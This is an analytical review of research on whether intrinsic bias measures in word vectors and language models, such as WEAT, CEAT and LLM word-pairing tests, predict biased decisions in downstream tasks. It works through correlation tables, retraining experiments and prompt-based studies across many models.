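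The assumption is more plausible for résumés and biographies, because people who write them are describing themselves. A woman's résumé is more likely than a man's to mention a women's college or a women's football team, so a biased association with the word "women's" could affect women in particular. The argument against the assumption is therefore strong for a program that sorts messages but much weaker for one that screens applicants.

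Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 models. Men and women had filled in blanks in sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", and the fairness measure was how much better a model matched the men's answers than the women's. They conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only whether each correlation was positive or negative. The sizes can be worked out from the scores they list for each model:

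| Intrinsic measure | Gap in matching the top answer | Gap in ranking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability score (ignoring its sign) | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| WEAT, word without a sentence | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| WEAT, word in a template | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Five of the six correlations are close to zero, which fits their conclusion. The sixth, 0.61, doesn't, because it means models with higher WEAT scores also tended to have larger gaps. Its p-value is about 0.03, and six unrelated measures would produce a result that extreme by chance roughly one time in seven. The gaps were also small, at most 1.63 percentage points for the top answer, which leaves little for any bias score to predict. The data support independence less strongly than the thought experiment does.

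### Did the tests and the tasks match?

One defence of association tests is that researchers compared them with the wrong tasks. WEAT's gender tests measure whether word vectors link women to family and the arts, and it is not obvious why that link would make a classifier miss abuse of women. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' English experiments, recall for classifiers built on unaltered vectors was six points lower for abuse of men than for abuse of women. Precision was ten points higher for tweets about men with FastText vectors, but four points higher for tweets about women with word2vec vectors.

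If mismatch is the problem, correlations should rise when the test and the task cover the same thing. The results partly support this. Coreference was the best-matched task, since WinoBias and WEAT both deal with careers, and it was the only one with a clear positive correlation. But that correlation appeared only with word2vec, not FastText, so a good match wasn't enough to produce one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that FastText is less predictable because it uses parts of words, so changing one word affects others that share those parts.

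Cao and colleagues tested the idea directly. Because three of their four task measures were about toxicity, they replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from the toxic-comments data. The average of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose from 0.11 to 0.39, and one of them, for gender and written text, reached 0.91. Correlations with tone fell for gender and race, as expected if the new words fit that task less well, but rose for religion. Many of the new correlations were still not significant. Using the same racial groups in both kinds of measure helped less, raising one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19 and another from −0.18 to 0.08.

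The choice of test text may matter even more than the choice of word lists. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied models trained to predict occupations from biographies, including some trained on data altered to reduce gender bias. They measured intrinsic bias by how easily a second program could extract a person's gender from the model's vectors. This measure accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of bias in the occupation predictions when they computed it on the biographies, but 2.5% when they computed it on WinoBias sentences.

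This is the best evidence for the mismatch defence, but it doesn't show that WEAT predicts bias in applications. The measure that predicted bias wasn't an association test, and it did so only on data from the task. A developer who already has that data can measure the system's errors directly.

Matching the sentences also helps intrinsic measures agree with a known bias in the training text. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, trained versions of BERT on sentences with planted links between occupations and groups, then ran every measure on the same large set of test sentences. SEAT's scores for individual occupations correlated at 0.64 with the planted gender bias. SEAT can compare only two groups, so for ethnicity and religion they used two related cosine measures, whose correlations with the planted bias ranged from −0.10 to 0.17. They didn't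 test any application.

### Could noise explain it?

Noisy data make real correlations look smaller. If a true correlation is 0.60, and the intrinsic and task measures each have a reliability of 0.50, the expected result is

$$0.60\times\sqrt{0.50\times0.50}=0.30$$

Random noise should therefore produce many weak positive correlations. It doesn't explain why more than half of the correlations in Cao and colleagues' table are negative, although small samples will make some of them negative.

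Systematic faults in the data can reverse a correlation, and Cao and colleagues found one. Some of the Wikipedia prompts about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped content, which made the models' continuations more negative for certain religions. After they filtered out those prompts, the correlation between CEAT and tone went from −0.42 to 0.11. The bad prompts probably caused the negative result, but no strong positive one was hiding behind it. (They also report that a correlation for stereotypes rose to 0.10, which is the figure it already had in their main results.)

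Text-generation settings can affect a task measure as much as data can. When GPT-2 continued five prompts 100 times each, raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%. It is hard to predict a task measure from any intrinsic score when the measure changes this much for reasons unrelated to any group.

### Does retraining overwrite the bias?

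To turn a model like BERT into a classifier, developers train it again on labelled examples, which changes its internal vectors. This retraining may remove an association measured earlier or replace it with a new one. If that is why the scores failed to predict the classifier's bias, they should predict it better when the vectors stay the same or when researchers measure them after retraining.

Neither prediction holds up well. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues froze their word vectors while they trained each system, so training couldn't overwrite them, but WEAT still didn't reliably predict the systems' bias. Cao and colleagues retrained their models for the two classification tasks but not for writing text, and the correlations averaged 0.01 both with and without retraining.

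In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) retrained seven BERT-type models, along with versions treated by three methods for reducing bias, for three tasks, including BiasInBios. They then measured intrinsic bias based on how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. Even after retraining, these measures correlated only weakly with bias in the tasks.

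They found that models treated to reduce their bias gradually picked it up again during retraining, partly from the task's texts and partly from the labels people had given those texts. This explains how a model can score well before retraining and still behave badly in use, but not why scores taken after retraining also failed to predict that behaviour.

Retraining also doesn't erase everything a model learned before. Schröder and colleagues describe an experiment by Steed and colleagues (2022) in which retraining accounted for most of the bias in two tasks. But cleaning up the task data removed that bias only from models with no earlier training. In the other models, some of the bias must have come from the earlier training, even though the usual scores were poor at predicting how much.

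## Do a generative model's associations predict its behaviour?

A generative model's associations predict its decisions fairly well when the decision task has the same content as the association test, but usually only weakly when the decision is about something else or comes in a different form. The strongest evidence for prediction comes from Bai and colleagues, who built a decision task to match their word-pairing test.

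### The Relative Decision Test

In the LLM Relative Decision Test, the model compares two people instead of judging each one alone. In one task, it writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben.

In another version, a Black and a white preschooler enter a drawing competition with the keywords "painful" and "joyful", and the model suggests who should draw which. Bai and colleagues kept the decisions mild so that no single answer would be clearly wrong, but a consistent tendency would still show bias. A decision scores 1 if it goes against the marginalised group and 0 if it goes the other way, so an unbiased model averages 0.5. The eight models scored significantly higher, and the t-value of 36.25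 over 26,529 decisions implies an average of about 0.61.

The models' decisions showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, the same number as in the pairing test, but the exceptions were different. The pairing test found no bias for Asian or Hispanic names, yet the decisions disadvantaged people with those names, so a tester who used the pairings to decide where to look for unfair decisions would have missed both groups. For Buddhism and body weight, the pairings showed bias but the decisions didn't.

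For GPT-4, Bai and colleagues also used each pairing score to predict the decision that followed it. They fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a biased decision:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+0.986\times\text{pairing score}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a biased decision and $b_0$ is a constant. Raising the pairing score by 1 multiplies the odds of a biased decision by $e^{0.986}$, or 2.68. Bai and colleagues say that the "chance" increases by 2.68, but the figure applies to the odds. If GPT-4 made biased decisions half the time at a pairing score of 0, the probability would be 73% at a score of 1 (95% interval 68% to 77%) and 60% at 0.43, the score for GPT-4's answer on gender and science.

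Pairing scores predicted GPT-4's decisions better than WEAT scores from OpenAI's embedding models did. That comparison is a little unfair to WEAT, because the vectors didn't come from GPT-4 itself. But pairing scores also predicted decisions better for Llama 3 8B, whose own vectors the researchers could read.

### One prompt for both tasks

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, with the pairings first. They wanted to copy studies of people, which compare each person's association score with that same person's behaviour. Separate runs of one model are not linked in this way.

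The drawback is that GPT-4's own pairings were still in its context when it made the decision. If it has just written "Julia" after "wedding" and "Ben" after "office", giving Julia the wedding workshop is consistent with what it wrote. This consistency would produce a correlation even if GPT-4's associations had no effect on decisions made in a fresh conversation.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and then tested their behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one, to measure how much difference this made. The tasks covered honesty about confidence, sycophancy (giving in to other people's wrong answers), risk-taking in a card game, and implicit bias. For each model, they correlated stated intentions or attitudes with behaviour over about 54 combinations of settings and questions, then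 averaged the results across models. The last column shows how well behaviour in one kind of conversation matched behaviour in the other.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The correlation for sycophancy disappeared once the earlier answers were no longer in the context, while most of the correlation for honesty remained. A correlation measured in a single conversation can therefore depend entirely on the earlier answers being there. These results concern stated intentions rather than associations, so they don't show that GPT-4's pairings would fail to predict its decisions in a separate conversation.

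In the implicit-bias row, the behaviour to be predicted was sorting in an IAT-style task. The more strongly a model's answers expressed an intention to sort without bias, the more its sorting followed the stereotype. The scoring may explain much of this odd result. Each task had two opposing policies, and Kocielnik and colleagues scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in question. A model would get a strong negative correlation and look very stable if its answers endorsed unbiased sorting and rejected biased sorting, but its sorting followed the stereotype under both policies. This would happen even if its stated intentions had no effect on its behaviour.

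Bai and colleagues could check their result by running the two tasks separately, averaging each task's scores for each stereotype, and correlating the two sets of averages. With 21 stereotypes, a correlation above about 0.43 would be significant.

### One candidate at a time

Bai and colleagues also ran the decision task without the comparison. GPT-4 wrote a profile of one person and answered yes or no to a proposed role. The table shows how often it answered yes.

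| Person | Favourable role | Unfavourable role |
|---|---|---|
| From a marginalised group | 97% | 85% |
| From the other group | 93% | 59% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is less biased when it assesses people one at a time. For favourable roles, the bias against marginalised groups disappeared. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, although it favoured the man for science when it had to choose between a man and a woman. For unfavourable roles, a gap of 26 percentage points remained.

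A pairing test also forces a choice between two groups, so it is more like ranking applicants against each other than checking each one against a fixed standard. An association score that predicts how a model ranks applicants may not reliably predict how it judges each one separately.

### Altruistic words and altruistic advice

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on altruism instead of social bias. In the association test, each model labelled 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", as "self-interest" or "other-interest". The scoring works like the pairing test's, so a model scores 1 if it labels every positive word "other-interest" and every negative word "self-interest".

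In the behaviour test, the models advised a friend in 17 situations with two options each, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. On average, they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Across the 24 models, the correlation between these choices and the association scores was 0.22 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.57). Mistral Nemo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had association scores of 0.96, but Mistral Nemo chose the altruistic option least often of all the models (48%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often (85%).

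The result is compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one. Andric calculates that a study of this size had a 71% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.50, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. Also, 42% of the models had association scores above 0.9. Scores this close to the maximum differ too little to predict differences in the models' behaviour.

The high scores aren't surprising. "Generous" means giving to others and "greedy" means wanting things for oneself, so a model can label these words correctly by knowing English. A link between women and weddings is different, because nothing in the meaning of "wedding" makes Julia the right answer.

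The behaviour measure is also rough. Each of the 17 scenarios accounts for about six percentage points of a model's score, and the standard deviation between models was only 8.8 points. Some of the "selfish" options may be good advice. In one scenario a stranger is drowning, and the choice is between waiting for help and swimming out. A model may advise a friend to wait because the friend could drown too.

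Andric mentions an earlier pilot in which the correlation across eight models was −0.63. With so few models, that isn't significant either. Andric also reports that every model in a pilot always chose a "balanced" third option. That would leave no variation to correlate, so the −0.63 must come from some other version of the task.

### Questionnaires on sexism and racism

Another group of researchers gave models the questionnaires that psychologists use for people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with what the models did in related tasks:

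- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and software counted stereotyped words.
- For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving to the same city, and the researchers checked whether white users got the better-off areas.
- For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

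The correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour in the task were weak or negative. Models that scored as less sexist or less racist often behaved worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised a woman's warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to have better racism scores but give more biased housing advice.

Scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires did correlate with each other, at 0.47, which is roughly what psychologists expect in people. Agreement between two tests is poor evidence that either predicts behaviour, since both may reflect how a model responds to sensitive questions.

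Unreliable answers may also have weakened the results. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions. But random noise pulls correlations towards zero and wouldn't make them strongly negative.

This study is weaker evidence against association tests than against questionnaires. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers safeguards that a request for a reference letter doesn't. Bai and colleagues designed the pairing test to avoid this problem. The failure of direct questions supports their reason for building an indirect test, but it doesn't show that the indirect test works better.

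### Short tests and bedtime stories

Reference letters and housing advice differ from a questionnaire in both subject and format. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) kept the subject the same and changed only the task. They compared short artificial tests ("trick tests") with tasks people might really set ("RUTEd evaluations", for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects").

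All the tests covered gender and the same 40 occupations. In one short test, the model read a WinoBias sentence about two workers and identified the one a pronoun referred to. In the other, the researchers gave it a fragment such as "accountant is" and measured the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the realistic tasks, the model wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of a person in the job who uses a software product, or a short paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation and counted pronouns to see whether each text was about a man or a woman.

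They calculated three scores. If $p_m$ and $p_f$ are the shares of male and female texts for an occupation, and $p_s$ and $p_a$ are the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype, the scores are averages over occupations:

$$\text{neutrality}=\overline{|p_m-p_f|},\qquad \text{skew}=\overline{p_m-p_f},\qquad \text{stereotype}=\overline{p_s-p_a}$$

A lower neutrality score is better. Suppose a model writes 90% of its engineers and 10% of its nurses as male. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, but its skew is 0 because the two jobs lean equally in opposite directions. If it writes 90% of both engineers and nurses as male, its neutrality and skew scores are 0.8 and its stereotype score is 0.

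The short version of the stereotype score came from the pronoun test, and the short versions of the other two scores came from the fragments. Of the three Llama 2 chat models, the middle-sized one had the least bias on all three short versions. In the realistic tasks, it came first in only two of nine comparisons (neutrality in the English exercises and skew in the bedtime stories). Picking a model at random would succeed in three of nine on average, so the short tests were a poor guide here. The results for Google's four Flan-PaLM models were similar.

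This study covered only seven models, and its nine comparisons all involve the same three of them, so it could easily miss a moderate relationship. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, which may be the more informative finding. A model that was fair in bedtime stories wasn't necessarily fair in user profiles. If two tasks have a correlation of zero across models, no single score, even from a better association test, can correlate above 0.71 with both of them.

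### Does a bias survive a change of prompt?

The highest correlations come from studies that keep nearly everything the same. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found that a model's gender bias in working out who a pronoun refers to was highly correlated with its bias after prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended this to more groups and kinds of prompt.

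One study tested two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on WinoBias sentences. It first measured which of two occupations each model gave a higher probability without task instructions. It then put the same sentences into multiple-choice prompts, with or without worked examples. For each occupation, the bias was the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one. Across 40 occupations, the biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

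On a question-answering benchmark, the lowest correlation for each category was:

| Category | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

The gender correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers changed the number of worked examples or chose examples that contradicted the stereotype. It was at least 0.97 when the models reasoned step by step. They also compared models before and after instruction training and found correlations above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon.

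A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way. It doesn't mean that the bias is as large as before. If four occupations have biases of 40, 20, −20 and −40 points, and a prompt halves all of them, the correlation is exactly 1. Something like this happened with the larger Llama model, whose average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under a plain prompt. (The table in the study gives identical results for the smaller Llama model and Mistral under that prompt, probably through a copying error, so their changes are less certain.)

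Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies found weak correlations because they measured bias differently before and after adaptation. Using one measure removes that problem but makes the test much easier to pass. The model answers questions about the same sentences twice, so the correlation is close to a measure of reliability. It shows that a prompt doesn't remove a model's bias on this task, but not that the bias carries over to reference letters or loan decisions.

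### Changing the association

Correlations can't show whether an association causes a decision. A researcher can test this more directly by changing the association and repeating the decision task, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did with word vectors. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues did the same with small versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2026).

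The training used questions about money, such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. It lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised that of the other answer and penalised any gap between the two probabilities. It also kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The penalty was necessary because without it, Gemma and Phi went from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other. Gemma ended up giving the stereotyped answer a probability of zero.

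The full method greatly reduced the association itself, cutting the gap between the two answers from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi.

The researchers then trained the original and altered models to predict employment, income above $50,000 and credit risk from descriptions of people. One of their fairness measures was the difference between the shares of men and women who got a positive prediction:

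| Model | Employment, before / after | Income, before / after | Credit, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.051 / 0.045 | 0.308 / 0.303 | 0.050 / 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.047 / 0.039 | 0.313 / 0.303 | 0.107 / 0.078 |
| Phi-3 | 0.075 / 0.073 | 0.342 / 0.331 | 0.138 / 0.070 |

Eight of these nine differences shrank, and 23 of 27 results improved when the other two fairness measures are included. This is the best evidence that associations have some influence on decisions, but the influence looks small. The training removed about 90% of the measured association, while the gender difference in income predictions fell by only 2–3%. Most of that difference probably comes from the income data, in which more men have high incomes, and the models learned it during the second round of training.

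The largest increases and decreases were both in credit. For Llama, the gender difference more than doubled. The credit data set is the smallest, so these figures are the least stable.

The study's significance tests support the method, but the 27 comparisons aren't independent, since they come from three models and three data sets. The study also lacks a control model given the same amount of extra training on something unrelated. The Gemma model with the reversed stereotype would have been a useful check, because if the association drives the decisions, reversing it should have shifted them further in women's favour than balancing it did.

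Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, changed the input instead of the model to study why content moderation models sometimes flag harmless comments as toxic. To find a model's associations, they prompted it to describe who might have written a comment and in what situation, then measured which topics were more prominent in the description than in the comment. The models added politics more for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly classified ones. This difference was weaker for the topic of the workplace.

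The researchers then took 5,000 harmless comments and put a short introduction before each, saying that it came from a discussion about a particular topic. The figures are changes in the share of comments wrongly flagged, in percentage points, compared with a neutral introduction:

| Topic | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Workplace | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.54 |
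| Republicans | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

In all three models, politics caused more false alarms than the workplace, and Republicans caused more than Democrats, as expected from the associations. The effects are small, about one percentage point or less, but they would add many false alarms on a site with millions of comments a day.

The associations did much worse at predicting which model would change most. GPT-4 Turbo generally had the strongest topic associations but the smallest changes, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most balanced of the three but had the largest changes. GPT-4 Turbo makes fewer false alarms overall, which may partly explain its small changes.

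### Does a closer match explain the disagreement?

The table puts the closest matches between test and behaviour at the top. The order is a judgement, especially in the middle.

| Study | What the test and the behaviour share | What the study compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | The same sentences and measure | Occupations, within each model | Correlation of 0.94 or more for gender |
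| Bai and colleagues | The same stereotypes, in one prompt | Answers from one model | Odds 2.68 times as high per point |
| Lum and colleagues | The same occupations and scores | Different models | No better than chance |
| Wang and colleagues | The same topics | Topics, within each model | Small changes in the expected direction |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | Gender and money | Each model before and after retraining | Mostly small improvements |
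| Jung and colleagues | The same broad attitude | Different models | Weak or negative correlations |
| Andric | The general idea of altruism | Different models | Correlation of 0.22, not significant |

How closely the association test matches the decision task explains much of this. The two closest matches gave the clearest positive results, and the two loosest gave none. Older research on word vectors also supports this, since WEAT's gender tests did best on a task that was also about careers. Bai and colleagues argue that their prediction succeeded because the content of their two tasks matched, though they admit that this matching may make the decision task less realistic.

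The study by Lum and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because it matched the occupations and the scores and still found no useful prediction. A shared subject is apparently not enough for one test to predict another if the model does a different task in each.

The results may also differ because of what each study compared (third column). The studies with positive results looked at which occupations, topics or answers showed more bias within a model, while the studies that found nothing compared different models. Almost any model will link nurses with women more than it does engineers, both in a short test and in a story, so a correlation across occupations will be high. It is harder to predict whether Llama is more biased than Gemma, because models also differ in their safeguards, reliability and interpretation of a prompt.

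In Bai and colleagues' study, associations only partly predicted which models made more biased decisions. Claude 3 Opus was among the most biased models in both the pairings and the decisions, and Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 7B were among the least biased in both. But larger models had stronger associations without making more biased decisions. The small models may also have shown less bias in both tasks because they answered partly at random.

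None of these studies varies the match and the kind of comparison separately, so they can't show which matters more. The texts that Lum and colleagues collected could help. For each model, someone could check whether the occupations that lean male in the short test also lean male in the bedtime stories. A high correlation would mean the short tests can predict which jobs a model will stereotype, even though they failed to identify the least biased model.
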